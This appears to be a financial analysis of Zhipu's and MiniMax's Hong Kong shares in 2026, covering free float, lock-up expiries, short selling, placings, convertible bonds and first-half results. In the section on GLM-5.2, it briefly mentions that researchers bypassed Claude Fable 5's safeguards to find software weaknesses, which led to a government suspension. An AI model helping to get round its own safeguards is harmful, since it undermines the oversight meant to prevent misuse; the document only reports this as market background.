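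Huxiu cites much larger estimates from Bloomberg, of HK$51 billion for Zhipu and up to HK$47 billion for MiniMax. It calls this money "passive", meaning it follows an index, but also says it would come from mainland investors through Stock Connect, a scheme that lets them buy Hong Kong shares. Most of those investors can choose whether to buy. Zhipu joined Stock Connect on 8 June, while Jiang reported that MiniMax might not be eligible until August. The estimates may have encouraged people to buy in late May, but little of this buying could have been compulsory on the day the shares joined the index.

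On 8 June, Zhipu rose 1.3% to HK$1,314 and MiniMax fell 8.4% to HK$506. The index lost 2.7% because strong US employment figures had weakened investors' hopes of interest-rate cuts.

### The fall in early June

From 29 May to 12 June, Zhipu's closing price fell 31% to HK$1,097 and MiniMax's fell 53% to HK$396. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) describes both shares as having fallen by about half. It compares MiniMax's closing prices on the two dates, but compares Zhipu's close on 12 June with its brief high on 29 May, which gives a fall of 45%.

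On 1 June, MiniMax began billing subscribers by the token instead of by the request. Under the old system, a short question counted the same as an agent's request containing 100,000 tokens, although the second cost MiniMax far more to process. Subscribers complained that the company had given them no notice and that they were using up their monthly allowances much faster than expected. MiniMax apologised that evening, let existing subscribers continue without a weekly limit, and promised larger allowances, GMT Eight reported.

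Zhipu had raised its prices several times without backing down as MiniMax did. The difference suggests that MiniMax's subscribers were more sensitive to price, although people also accept an announced price rise more easily than a sudden change to a plan they have already bought.

The fall in both shares also had other causes. Cornerstone investors would be free to sell in early July, and both companies had just announced plans to sell shares on the mainland. Money was also moving into very large new listings, such as that of the rocket company SpaceX, which went public on 12 June. The general market explains only a small part of the fall, since the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 8.4% in a month.

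Lee argues in *From scarcity to execution* that the approaching end of the lock-up is too simple an explanation. Many companies' lock-ups end six months after listing, and the important question is whether the holders want to sell. He thinks investors had paid for scarcity, because Zhipu and MiniMax were among the very few developers of large language models whose shares anyone could buy, and that investors were now asking when the companies would make money. This explanation fits MiniMax fairly well, but Zhipu's shares more than doubled in the roughly six trading days after the low point he describes.

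### GLM-5.2 and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June and planned to release it free later that week. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that the model could work with a million tokens of text and that Coding Plan subscribers could use it for a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. On Monday Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% and closed up 32.8% at HK$1,457, AASTOCKS reported. JPMorgan had also raised its target price for Zhipu. MiniMax gained 7% the same day, although JPMorgan had downgraded it.

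Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on Monday 22 June. The shares rose as much as 42% to HK$2,980 in the morning and closed at HK$2,410, up 15.1%, according to Chang and Feng in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model had come second in the world on Code Arena's ranking for front-end web development. JPMorgan had raised its revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2030 by between 7% and 16%, and now expected Zhipu to make a profit in 2028. But the closing price had risen 120% since 12 June, far more than JPMorgan had raised its revenue forecasts.

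In *Zhipu share sale*, Dina (2026) argues for another explanation, that the US government accidentally created an opening for Zhipu by making Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, the only model ahead of GLM-5.2 in that ranking.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The order followed a report describing how Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The government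 lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The dates fit Dina's explanation. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, which was early Saturday in Hong Kong, so investors there had their first chance to react on Monday, when the shares jumped. But GLM-5.2 came out the same weekend, and the two effects cannot be separated using share prices alone.

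The suspension probably brought Zhipu few customers directly. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and people who lost it could still use Anthropic's older models. Nearly all of Zhipu's 2025 revenue came from China, where Anthropic did not offer Claude. Dina's explanation is more convincing if investors were thinking further ahead. Companies in Europe and Asia had just seen that Washington could cut off an American model overnight, which gave them a reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup, especially one whose weights they could download.

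The return of Fable 5 is only a weak test of this idea. Zhipu fell 16% in one day in early July, just after the model returned, but MiniMax fell 14% and two large Chinese chipmakers fell 10% and 13%. The Standard's *Hong Kong shares close higher SMIC dives 10pc* attributes the falls to reports that Meta planned to sell spare computing power, which would affect all four companies.

### How much the business results explain

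A simple way to separate business growth from enthusiasm is to compare the growth in each share price with the growth in revenue.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Share price, offer to close on 29 May | × 13.7 | × 5.1 |
| Latest annualised revenue compared with 2025 revenue | × 2.4 (end of March) | × 3.8 (May) |
| Rise in price not matched by revenue | × 5.7 | × 1.3 |

By this measure, revenue growth accounts for most of MiniMax's rise up to the end of May, but for much less of Zhipu's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Zhipu because its revenue figure is two months older, but even if its revenue had doubled again in April and May, the unexplained part of the rise would still be nearly threefold. Annualised revenue also makes both companies look stronger, since it assumes that one good month or quarter will continue for a year. And January's share prices already reflected some expected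 growth, so only growth beyond that would justify a higher price.

Share prices depend on future profits, and the outlook had improved a lot since January. Zhipu had shown that it could charge more and still gain customers, which was hard to imagine during the price war. JPMorgan expected its 2026 revenue to be more than six times that of 2025. But Zhipu's shares closed on 22 June at almost 21 times their offer price. Even if investors had expected no growth in January and fully accepted JPMorgan's forecast in June, the forecast would leave a more than threefold rise unexplained.

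The daily pattern also suggests that enthusiasm and the scarcity of shares mattered a great deal at Zhipu. According to PortfoliosLab, the shares rose on only 53% of trading days up to the session before 22 June. The gains on four of those days (12 February, 20 February, 15 June and that last session) together tripled the price. New models came out on or just before two of the four, but investors can learn little from a model release about how much customers will pay or what it will cost to serve them. The small free float probably magnified these moves.

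MiniMax's shares, by contrast, had fallen to HK$424 by 15 June. That was 2.6 times their offer price of HK$165, while annualised revenue was 3.8 times the 2025 figure. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of MiniMax's current sales than they had in the offering.

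## Cornerstone investors, the small free float and the lock-up expiry of July 2026

Only about 4% of Zhipu's shares and 5% of MiniMax's were free to trade during the rally. Cornerstone investors had bought more than half of the shares sold at each listing and agreed not to sell them for six months. Lock-ups also bound earlier investors. Zhipu's cornerstone investors became free to sell on 8 July 2026, and its shares rose 13%. The lock-up on about 150 million MiniMax shares, almost half of the company, expired on 9 July, and MiniMax's share price fell 18%.

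### Who the cornerstone investors were

Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors paid HK$2.98 billion of the HK$4.35 billion it raised at listing. The share numbers below come from Zhipu's allotment announcement of 7 January, and the costs are those numbers times the offer price of HK$116.20.

| Investor | Shares | Cost (HK$ million) | Share of offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSC International Investment Fund (Qizhi portfolio) | 11,985,900 | 1,393 | 32.0% |
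| WT Asset Management | 3,006,500 | 349 | 8.0% |
| GF Fund | 2,812,300 | 327 | 7.5% |
| Taikang Life | 2,008,800 | 233 | 5.4% |
| Perseverance Asset Management | 1,941,800 | 226 | 5.2% |
| 3W Fund | 1,205,200 | 140 | 3.2% |
| Optimas Capital | 669,600 | 78 | 1.8% |
| Wusong (霧凇) | 645,400 | 75 | 1.7% |
| Shanghai Gaoyi, with a CICC company | 602,600 | 70 | 1.6% |
| JinYi Capital | 468,700 | 54 | 1.3% |
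| Luster LightTech's international arm | 334,800 | 39 | 0.9% |
| Total | 25,681,600 | 2,984 | 68.6% |

JSC, JinYi and Luster were close associates of existing shareholders, and together they took half of the cornerstone shares. Luster was also a Zhipu customer. The Exchange allowed them to buy on condition that they got no preferential treatment beyond the guaranteed allotment every cornerstone investor received.

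JSC took almost a third of the offering, and its backers were probably Beijing government funds. Zhipu put JSC's total holding at listing at 33.16 million shares, so it must have had 21.18 million before the offering. An AI fund, Zhongguancun Science City and a Daxing industry fund already held exactly that many shares between them. Zhongguancun and Daxing are both parts of Beijing. A few other holders had stakes of identical size, so the match is good evidence but not proof.

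MiniMax had 14 cornerstone investors, who committed HK$2.72 billion. They included Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*. Yicai's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* also names Aspex Management and Mirae Asset. At HK$165 a share, they bought about 16.5 million shares, or 56% of those sold at listing. Alibaba was already a large shareholder.

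The cornerstone investors all paid the same price as other buyers. Zhipu's could not sell until after 7 July 2026, and MiniMax's could not sell until after 8 July. MiniMax told investors that the arrangement would improve its image and show "full confidence in our business and prospects", according to Webull. A six-month commitment shows some confidence, but the guaranteed allotment was also valuable, since about three-quarters of the public applicants for Zhipu shares received none.

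### Working out the free float

Lock-ups also covered the shares that existed before the offering, so the free float is the shares sold in the offering minus those bought by cornerstone investors.

| Million shares | Zhipu at listing | Zhipu after over-allotment | MiniMax after over-allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the offering | 37.42 | 43.03 | 33.58 |
| Cornerstone shares | 25.68 | 25.68 | 16.5 |
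| Free to trade | 11.74 | 17.35 | 17.1 |
| All shares | 440.23 | 445.84 | 313.64 |
| Free float | 2.7% | 3.9% | 5.4% |

These results agree with HSBC's estimates of 4% for Zhipu and 5% for MiniMax, which Yu and Vishnoi reported in May in *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*. In June, Lee was still using the figure of 11.74 million shares for Zhipu, which leaves out the over-allotment shares, and so expected its free float to triple when the lock-up ended. With those shares included, the free float grew to about two and a half times its earlier size.

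Zhipu also reported a "public float" of 46.73% at listing, which included shares that could not yet be sold. Hong Kong's rules count shareholders as part of the public if they have no close connection with the company, even if a lock-up prevents them from selling. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) confirms that Zhipu met the required minimum of 10% of the listed class of shares. The public float was about 17 times the number of shares available for sale.

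Half of Zhipu's shares were unlisted, so they could not trade in Hong Kong even without a lock-up. A company incorporated in mainland China can list some of its shares in Hong Kong, as H shares, and leave the rest unlisted. After the over-allotment, Zhipu had 224.5 million unlisted shares, 178.3 million H shares that earlier investors had converted from unlisted shares, and the 43.0 million H shares sold in the offering.

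### How 17 million shares can value a whole company

A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by all its shares, including those that nobody can sell. On 22 June, Zhipu closed at HK$2,410, which gave it a market value of HK$1.07 trillion, but the shares that investors could trade were worth HK$42 billion.

Suppose Zhipu trades at HK$2,000 and a fund wants to buy 200,000 shares. Few holders want to sell, so the fund must raise its bids to HK$2,100 to buy them all. It spends about HK$410 million, and Zhipu's market value rises by HK$44.6 billion, more than a hundred times as much. (The size of the price rise is an assumption, but the rest is arithmetic.) Selling lowers the market value in the same way.

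Trades in a small number of shares set the price of any listed company on a given day. If other holders think the price is too high, they can usually sell, which pushes it back down. At Zhipu, holders of 96% of the shares could not sell, even if they thought HK$2,100 was too much, so the price mostly reflected the views of the investors who most wanted the remaining 4%. Zhipu had warned in its allotment announcement that trades in even a small number of shares could move the price substantially.

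Both the small free floats and the shortage of listed companies that develop large language models supported the share prices. The end of a lock-up does not add to the number of such companies, which is one reason why it need not bring a high share price down. New listings would ease the shortage, and HSBC expected those of StepFun, Moonshot and Baichuan to "reduce the scarcity premium".

### Why it was hard to bet against the shares

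An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short by borrowing shares from a holder, selling them, and later buying the same number back to return. If the price has fallen, the investor keeps the difference, less a borrowing fee. Hong Kong bans short selling unless the seller has first arranged to borrow the shares.

In May, borrowing MiniMax shares cost around 39% of their value a year, and borrowing Zhipu shares cost around 27%. The fee for an ordinary, heavily traded share is about 0.25%. Yu and Vishnoi took these figures from the data company S3 Partners.

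Zhipu's shares were probably hard to borrow partly because so many had gone to small investors, who seldom lend their shares. About 7.5 million of the 17.35 million tradable shares went to 50,907 members of the public, an average of 147 each. Professional investors other than the cornerstones received only about 9.9 million.

The borrowing fee alone should not have stopped a determined sceptic, because it builds up daily and would have come to about 4% for Zhipu and 6% for MiniMax from mid-May to the end of the lock-ups. A sudden rise in the share price was a much more serious risk. The gains that Yu and Vishnoi report imply mid-May prices of roughly HK$1,115 for Zhipu and HK$825 for MiniMax. Someone who shorted MiniMax then and bought it back on 12 June, at HK$396, would have made about HK$430 a share and paid about HK$20 in fees. The same bet on Zhipu, closed on 22 June, would have lost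 almost HK$1,300 a share, more than the short seller had received from selling it. A lender can also recall the shares at any time, and with so few on the market, the short seller might have to pay a very high price to replace them.

Investors had few other ways to bet on a fall. There were hardly any put warrants, which gain value when shares fall. Banks including JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley had, however, issued at least 26 call warrants on each company since late April. Call warrants let the holder buy shares at a set price, so they gain value when the shares rise. A bank that issues them usually buys some of the shares to protect itself, which may have helped push prices up.

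Yu and Vishnoi also cite S&P Global data showing that short positions were below 4% of all shares at each company. At Zhipu, 4% of all shares was 17.8 million, more than the entire free float, so short positions below that level could still have been large relative to the shares available to trade.

Short selling continued after the lock-ups ended. *截至06/11/2026指明股份合計須申報淡倉* (2026), published by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, lists reported short positions of 11.3 million shares in Zhipu and 14.8 million in MiniMax on 6 November. Zhipu's figure equalled about a quarter of the shares free to trade after the July expiry. Some of the MiniMax positions were probably hedges rather than bets on a fall. MiniMax had issued convertible bonds in July, and investors who buy such bonds often sell the company's shares short to reduce their risk.

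### The expiry, day by day

Both companies published the lock-up expiry dates in January, so investors had months of warning. Both stocks fell sharply in the first half of June, and Zhipu's fell again at the start of July.

| July 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 | about HK$1,790 | about HK$345 |
| Monday 6 | −14.6% | −3.3% |
| Tuesday 7 | HK$1,610, about +5% | −2.3% in the morning |
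| Wednesday 8 | +13%, to about HK$1,820 | close of about HK$363 |
| Thursday 9 | – | −18%, to about HK$298 |
| Friday 10 | – | −9.8%, to HK$268.60 |

(The approximate prices are worked back from percentage changes and from published values of the locked shares.)

On the Tuesday, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) valued the two companies' shares about to be released from lock-up at HK$90 billion. Stevan Tam of the broker Fulbright Financial told Chan that investors might want to lock in profits, and that large sales of new shares could add to the pressure. Across Hong Kong, lock-ups on about HK$240 billion of shares were due to end that month.

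Zhipu's cornerstone investors could sell their shares from a Wednesday in July 2026. Most had pledged to keep them, and the price rose 13%, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). Because the shares had fallen on Monday, the rise left them only about 2% above their price of the previous Friday. MiniMax's shares also gained about 11% between midday on Tuesday and the close on Wednesday, so part of Zhipu's rise probably reflected a general recovery in Chinese AI shares.

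When MiniMax's lock-up expired on the Thursday, its shares fell 18%. *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026) reports that they fell another 9.8% on Friday. Only the Thursday fall is fairly clean evidence of the lock-up's effect, because on Friday investors were also reacting to MiniMax's plan to raise HK$16 billion from new shares and convertible bonds. The shares lost 26% over the two days but were still 63% above the offer price.

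### Why the published percentages differ

News reports gave very different figures for the proportion of each company's shares being released from lock-up, mostly because reporters counted different shares and divided by different totals.

| | Shares coming free | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 25.68 million | 440.2 million, all shares at listing | 5.83% |
| Zhipu | 25.68 million | 445.8 million, all shares after the over-allotment | 5.76% |
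| Zhipu | 25.68 million | 215.7 million, H shares at listing | 11.9% |
| MiniMax | 16.5 million, cornerstone investors only | 313.6 million, all shares | 5.3% |
| MiniMax | 150 million, all holders | 313.6 million, all shares | 48% |
| MiniMax | 150 million, all holders | 232.5 million, Class A shares | 65% |

The sources all give the same number of Zhipu shares, but their percentages differ because they divide by different share totals. Zhipu's own figure of 5.83% dates from before the over-allotment. Sun (2026) uses the later figure of 5.76%, which was correct by July. Lee's 11.9% leaves the unlisted shares out of the total.

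Reports on MiniMax's lock-up expiry differ in which shareholders they count. The Standard (2026) counted only the cornerstone investors' 16.5 million shares, worth HK$5.7 billion. This made MiniMax's expiry look much smaller than Zhipu's, which The Standard valued at HK$46 billion. Chan's figure of 150 million shares also includes those held by pre-listing investors, so it is the better guide to how many shares could reach the market.

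HSBC estimated that 65% of MiniMax would become free to sell in July. Yu and Vishnoi describe this as a share of the whole company, but it matches 150 million shares divided by the number of Class A shares, the only kind that trades. A July news brief by Public Technologies (2026) gives the number of Class A shares at the end of June. HSBC may instead have assumed that everyone except the founders would be free to sell, which would give about 67% of the whole company. The 48% figure is the one to compare with Zhipu's 5.76%. It uses the total number of shares before that month's sale of new ones, as given in MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* (2026).

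### Why one share rose and the other fell

The release at MiniMax added shares equal to nearly nine times its existing free float, while Zhipu's added one and a half times. The values were closer, at about HK$54 billion for MiniMax and HK$41 billion for Zhipu, based on closing prices the day before. But Zhipu was worth about six times as much as MiniMax, so the new supply was far smaller in proportion to what its investors already owned.

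The two releases differed in size mainly because the companies were incorporated in different places. Chinese company law barred all of Zhipu's pre-listing shareholders from selling for a year. That restriction does not apply to MiniMax, a Cayman Islands company, and many of its early investors could sell after six months. Under the Exchange's rules alone, two of Zhipu's early investors, Legend Capital and Meituan, could have sold 44.3 million shares in July, which would have nearly tripled the number of Zhipu shares released from lock-up that month.

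Profit-taking, which Tam expected, does not explain the difference well. At HK$1,610, Zhipu's shares were worth almost 14 times what its cornerstone investors had paid, while MiniMax's, at HK$363, were worth a little over twice what its cornerstone investors had paid. If large profits were enough to make people sell, Zhipu's shares should have fallen more than MiniMax's.

The identity of the holders probably mattered more. JSC and its associates could sell 12 million shares in July but had to keep another 21 million until January 2027. If selling the 12 million had pushed the price down, the 21 million they still held would have lost value. If JSC does represent Beijing's local government, it also had policy reasons to support a prominent local company. At MiniMax, by contrast, the shares leaving lock-up belonged largely to early backers, who had paid much less than the offer price. Venture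 funds among them eventually have to return money to their own investors.

These holders did not all sell, however. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder, held about 38 million MiniMax shares (13.7%) before the offering and about 40 million (11.36%) in August. Its percentage fell only because MiniMax had issued new shares. Alibaba had bought more shares as a cornerstone investor and may have sold some of those, but it evidently kept a large stake. Other early investors may have sold on 9 July, or traders may have sold because they expected early investors to do so.

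The pledges by Zhipu's cornerstone investors to hold their shares plausibly explain the rise on 8 July, since many people had been selling because they expected those investors to sell. But a pledge is weaker than a lock-up unless it is part of a contract. Investors also benefit from announcing that they will hold, because the announcement supports the value of their shares. A pledge from JSC, JinYi or Luster would be the most believable, because their associates had older stakes that they could not yet sell.

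News about the two businesses explains the longer trend better than it explains these three days. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the sell-off as widening an existing split between the companies. By July, Zhipu had a highly ranked coding model and had raised its prices repeatedly, while MiniMax had upset subscribers with its new billing system. This could have made MiniMax's shareholders more eager to sell. But if worries about the business had been the immediate cause, MiniMax's shares should not have risen on Wednesday and then fallen 18% on the day the lock-up ended.

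The size of the release and the mix of holders therefore seem to be the best explanations, though two companies in one week are too little evidence to determine how much each contributed. Zhipu's experience in July is also weak evidence of what happens when its early investors can sell, because almost none of them could sell then.

### What comes free in January 2027

Zhipu's early investors are locked in until 7 January 2027. The next day, 178.3 million H shares, or 40% of the company, become free to trade, about seven times as many as in July. This would raise the free float from 43 million shares to 221 million, not counting any shares issued since. The 178.3 million shares were worth about HK$76 billion at the price of about HK$426 that the regulator used to value short positions on 6 November.

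Investors own nearly all of this 40%, though HSBC described its owners as "employees and others". Two partnerships hold 10 million of the H shares for staff. Legend Capital has 27.1 million, Meituan 17.2 million, Tencent 6.9 million and Prosperity7 5.0 million, and dozens of smaller funds have most of the rest. Many of these holders are venture funds or companies, as at MiniMax, but some are local government funds from several cities. As a share of the whole company, the release is also much closer in size to MiniMax's in July than to Zhipu's own that month.

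Zhipu's founders will add little to the supply at first. They and their holding vehicles own 133 million shares, whose lock-up also ends in January. Only the 10 million in the staff partnerships are H shares, and the founders cannot sell the rest on the Hong Kong exchange unless they first convert them to H shares.

At MiniMax, the shares due for release in January belong mainly to Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi. Their lock-up would have lasted until January 2028 if the Exchange had not reclassified MiniMax as a commercial company in the spring. MiniMax's *Our Controlling Shareholders* lists 5 million Class A and 74.1 million Class B shares under Yan's control, and Yun has the other 7 million Class B shares. These holdings made up about a quarter of the company after the July share sale.

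Yan has a strong reason to keep most of his shares, because a Class B share loses its ten votes when he sells it. He could sell his 5 million Class A shares, about 1.4% of the company, and give up very little control.

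## New capital, half-year results and falling prices from July to December 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax sold new shares as soon as their July lock-ups ended. Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion on 9 July, and MiniMax raised HK$16 billion the next day, partly by issuing convertible bonds. Zhipu raised another HK$39.3 billion in September. Zhipu's first-half revenue was five times that of a year earlier, but both companies' share prices kept falling. By late November, Zhipu's shares were almost 90% below their June high, and MiniMax's had closed at little more than half their offer price.

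### The July share sales

A listed company can raise money within a day through a placing, in which a bank offers new shares to a few large investors at a discount to the market price. The company does not need a separate vote if its shareholders have already authorised the board to issue shares. Zhipu's shareholders had done this on 22 June, allowing the board to issue new shares equal to up to 20% of the existing total.

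Zhipu signed the placing agreement before the market opened on 9 July, the morning after its shares had jumped 13%. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), it offered 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each. The price was 13% below the previous close of HK$1,825 and 6.7% below the average of the last five closes. Linklaters, which again advised Zhipu, calls the placing by far Asia's largest technology and AI share sale of the year.

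The discount to the previous close came to HK$4.7 billion, almost as much as the HK$5.0 billion that Zhipu had raised through its listing. The sale still turned out very well for the existing shareholders. Zhipu received HK$31.4 billion for 19.78 million shares that were worth only HK$6.4 billion at the price on the morning of 20 November.

Large American institutions could buy shares, unlike in January, probably because US limits on investment in Chinese AI can exempt shares that already trade on an exchange.

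Zhipu needed the money because by 30 June it had spent HK$4.59 billion, or about 94%, of the HK$4.90 billion it had netted from the listing, which it had planned in its prospectus to spend over three years. It planned to spend the July proceeds by the end of 2027 on research and computing, expansion and acquisitions, and working capital, but did not say how much would go to each.

MiniMax sold 35.6 million new Class A shares at HK$268 each, 9.9% below the 9 July close of HK$297.40. The sale raised HK$9.54 billion, or HK$9.44 billion after costs. MiniMax also issued HK$6.5 billion of bonds due in 2027, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$335 each. Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reports that 80% of the money was for AI infrastructure and model research, including new chips and faster networks, and the rest was for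 selling agent products at home and abroad.

Sources disagree about the interest on MiniMax's bonds. The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds* gives a rate of 2.75% a year and repayment at 102.75% of the original amount, while MiniMax calls the bonds "zero coupon", meaning they pay no interest. Both could be nearly right if holders receive the 2.75% as part of the final repayment. In that case, MiniMax would owe about HK$6.68 billion in 2027 if nobody converted their bonds into shares. The formal borrower is a Cayman Islands subsidiary, according to Maples Group, a law firm that advised on the sale.

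| Sale | New shares (million) | Price (HK$) | Discount to last close | Raised from shares (HK$ billion) | Raised from bonds (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, listing | 43.0 | 116.20 | – | 5.00 | – |
| MiniMax, listing | 33.6 | 165 | – | 5.54 | – |
| Zhipu, July | 19.8 | 1,588 | 13.0% | 31.41 | – |
| MiniMax, July | 35.6 | 268 | 9.9% | 9.54 | 6.50 |
| Zhipu, September | 22.0 | 714 | 10.0% | 15.68 | 23.65 |

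(The listing rows include the over-allotment shares.)

In July Zhipu raised six times as much as it had at its January listing, while selling fewer than half as many shares. MiniMax sold slightly more shares than it had in January, raised less than twice as much from them, and borrowed the rest of its new capital. Together the two companies raised HK$97 billion (US$12.5 billion) in 2026, of which HK$10.5 billion came from the listings.

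### Zhipu's bonds and the cash it may owe

Zhipu had promised the bank that handled the July placing not to issue more shares for 60 days after the sale closed on 13 July. That period ended on 11 September, and Zhipu signed its next deal the next day. Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) reports that Zhipu had by then used up the proceeds of the listing and nearly 35% of those from the July placing, and that its spending had risen faster than it expected.

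Zhipu spent 35 per cent of the July money, about HK$11 billion, in no more than two months. That is more than four times the research expenses it recorded for the whole first half of the year. Some of the money probably went on repaying loans for computing, which the July plan allowed, or on paying for computing in advance, so this may not be a normal rate of spending.

In September, Zhipu placed 21.97 million shares at HK$714, 10% below the last close of HK$793. The shares had already fallen steeply that week, and Eastmoney's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026) puts the discount to the five-day average at almost 20%. Zhipu also issued RMB20.14 billion (about US$3.0 billion) of bonds that mature in September 2027 and can be converted into shares at HK$892.50 each, 12.55% above the last close and 25% above the placing price. Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reports that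 the placing closed on 16 September and the bond sale on 18 September, and that the bonds were to trade in Vienna.

The bonds pay no interest, and buyers paid 100.5% of the principal, slightly more than they will get back (吕, 2026, *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元*). They accepted these terms because each bond includes a right to buy Zhipu shares at a fixed price.

| Zhipu's share price at maturity | What holders do | Value to them per RMB100 of principal | Cash Zhipu must pay |
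|---|---|---|---|
| HK$400 | take repayment | RMB100 | RMB20.14 billion |
| HK$892.50 | either | RMB100 | RMB20.14 billion or nothing |
| HK$1,200 | convert | RMB134 | nothing |

Holders therefore profit if the shares soar. If the shares collapse, they lose only the extra 0.5% and the interest they could have earned elsewhere, as long as Zhipu can pay.

Zhipu borrowed for a year at no interest. If holders convert, it will have issued 26.4 million shares. Raising the same amount by selling shares at HK$714 would have required 33 million. The risk is that Zhipu will have to repay everything at once. The debt is fixed in yuan but must be paid in dollars, so the dollar amount will rise if the yuan strengthens.

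That risk looks considerable at November's prices. The shares would have to rise 176% from HK$323.60 before conversion was worthwhile. If Zhipu sold new shares at HK$323.60 to repay the bonds, it would need to issue about 73 million, or 15% of the company. None of the bonds had been converted by the end of November.

Zhipu's ability to repay the bonds also depends on how fast it spends. After the September deal, it had roughly HK$60 billion left from its July and September fundraising, including the borrowed money. At HK$5.5 billion a month, the rate implied by its use of the July proceeds, this would last about 11 months, and the bonds mature after 12. This estimate is pessimistic because the first two months probably included one-off payments and revenue was growing quickly. Even so, Zhipu will probably have to set aside much of the money or raise more in 2027. It earmarked 60% of the September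 proceeds for models and computing and 15% for expansion and acquisitions. The other 25%, for working capital and strengthening its balance sheet, would cover only about two-fifths of the debt.

Nearly all of the growth in Zhipu's share count came from the placings. The November total is from Zhipu's monthly return to the Exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026).

| | Shares added (million) | Total (million) |
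|---|---|---|
| Listing, 8 January | – | 440.2 |
| Over-allotment, February | 5.6 | 445.8 |
| Placing, July | 19.8 | 465.6 |
| Placing, September | 22.0 | 487.6 |
| If all the bonds convert | 26.4 | 514.0 |

A shareholder who owned 1% of Zhipu at the listing and bought no more shares owned 0.90% by November, a small dilution for the HK$47 billion that the two placings raised. MiniMax's July placing diluted its shareholders by about 10% and raised a fifth as much.

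### Results for the first half of 2026

Zhipu earned more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Those for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures.

| RMB million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
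|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 | 533.4 | 953.9 |
| – cloud (API and subscriptions) | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| – on-premise | 161.8 | 372.1 | 128.7 |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| – cloud | −0.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| – on-premise | 59.1% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 | 1,585.7 | 2,131.2 |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,360.3 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 | 1,430.0 | 1,964.1 |

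Cloud services supplied 86.5% of Zhipu's revenue, up from 15.2% a year earlier, while on-premise work shrank by a fifth. Zhipu attributes the decline partly to choosing projects more selectively and partly to customers moving from their own machines to its API. Cloud services are less profitable than on-premise projects, so the shift lowered the overall gross margin even though the cloud margin improved.

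The smaller net loss is misleading because the listing ended the debt to early investors, cutting the charge for that debt's growth from RMB429 million to RMB22 million. Without that charge and share-based pay, the adjusted loss grew by 12% from a year earlier and by 37% from the previous half-year. Zhipu also booked RMB144 million as its share of profits at companies in which it has a stake, and RMB50 million of investment gains. Excluding these items from both years, the adjusted loss grew by about 22%, but it fell relative to revenue, to about RMB2.1 per yuan from RMB4.4 in 2025.

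Two of Zhipu's other claims are hard to reconcile with its cloud margin. It reports that its average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, and that the cost of processing a token fell by 80%. If both changes had applied to all its sales, its margin would have risen from about 22% to above 90%, but it reached only 24.6%. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the accounts end in June and the cheap GLM-5.3-Flash came out in August. The cost figure may also describe only the newest chips and models, and Zhipu may have given free users a lot of computing.

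Zhipu had RMB3.99 billion of cash on 30 June, up from RMB2.26 billion in December, but it had also borrowed another RMB1.54 billion from banks. It had received the listing proceeds as well, so about RMB4.1 billion left its cash balance in six months. That is nearly RMB700 million a month, roughly three times the estimated rate for 2025. Some of that may have gone into short-term investments, and Zhipu spent up to RMB361 million of it on a company that owned property and equipment. At that pace, the cash would have lasted about six months without new money.

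Growth then accelerated. Annualised revenue from the cloud platform rose from US$1.0 billion in early July to US$1.6 billion at the end of August, according to 证券时报's *智谱，约50亿美元融资落定* (2026). The August figure is equivalent to about US$133 million a month, more than the US$123 million the platform earned in the whole first half.

The July figure is surprisingly high, though, because annualised revenue of US$1.0 billion requires about US$83 million a month, and cloud revenue averaged about US$20 million a month in the first half. It is plausible either that sales rose sharply after GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June or that the annualised figure includes subscription payments that Zhipu had received but would record as revenue only over the following months. The accounts are a better basis than the annualised figure for comparing Zhipu with other companies.

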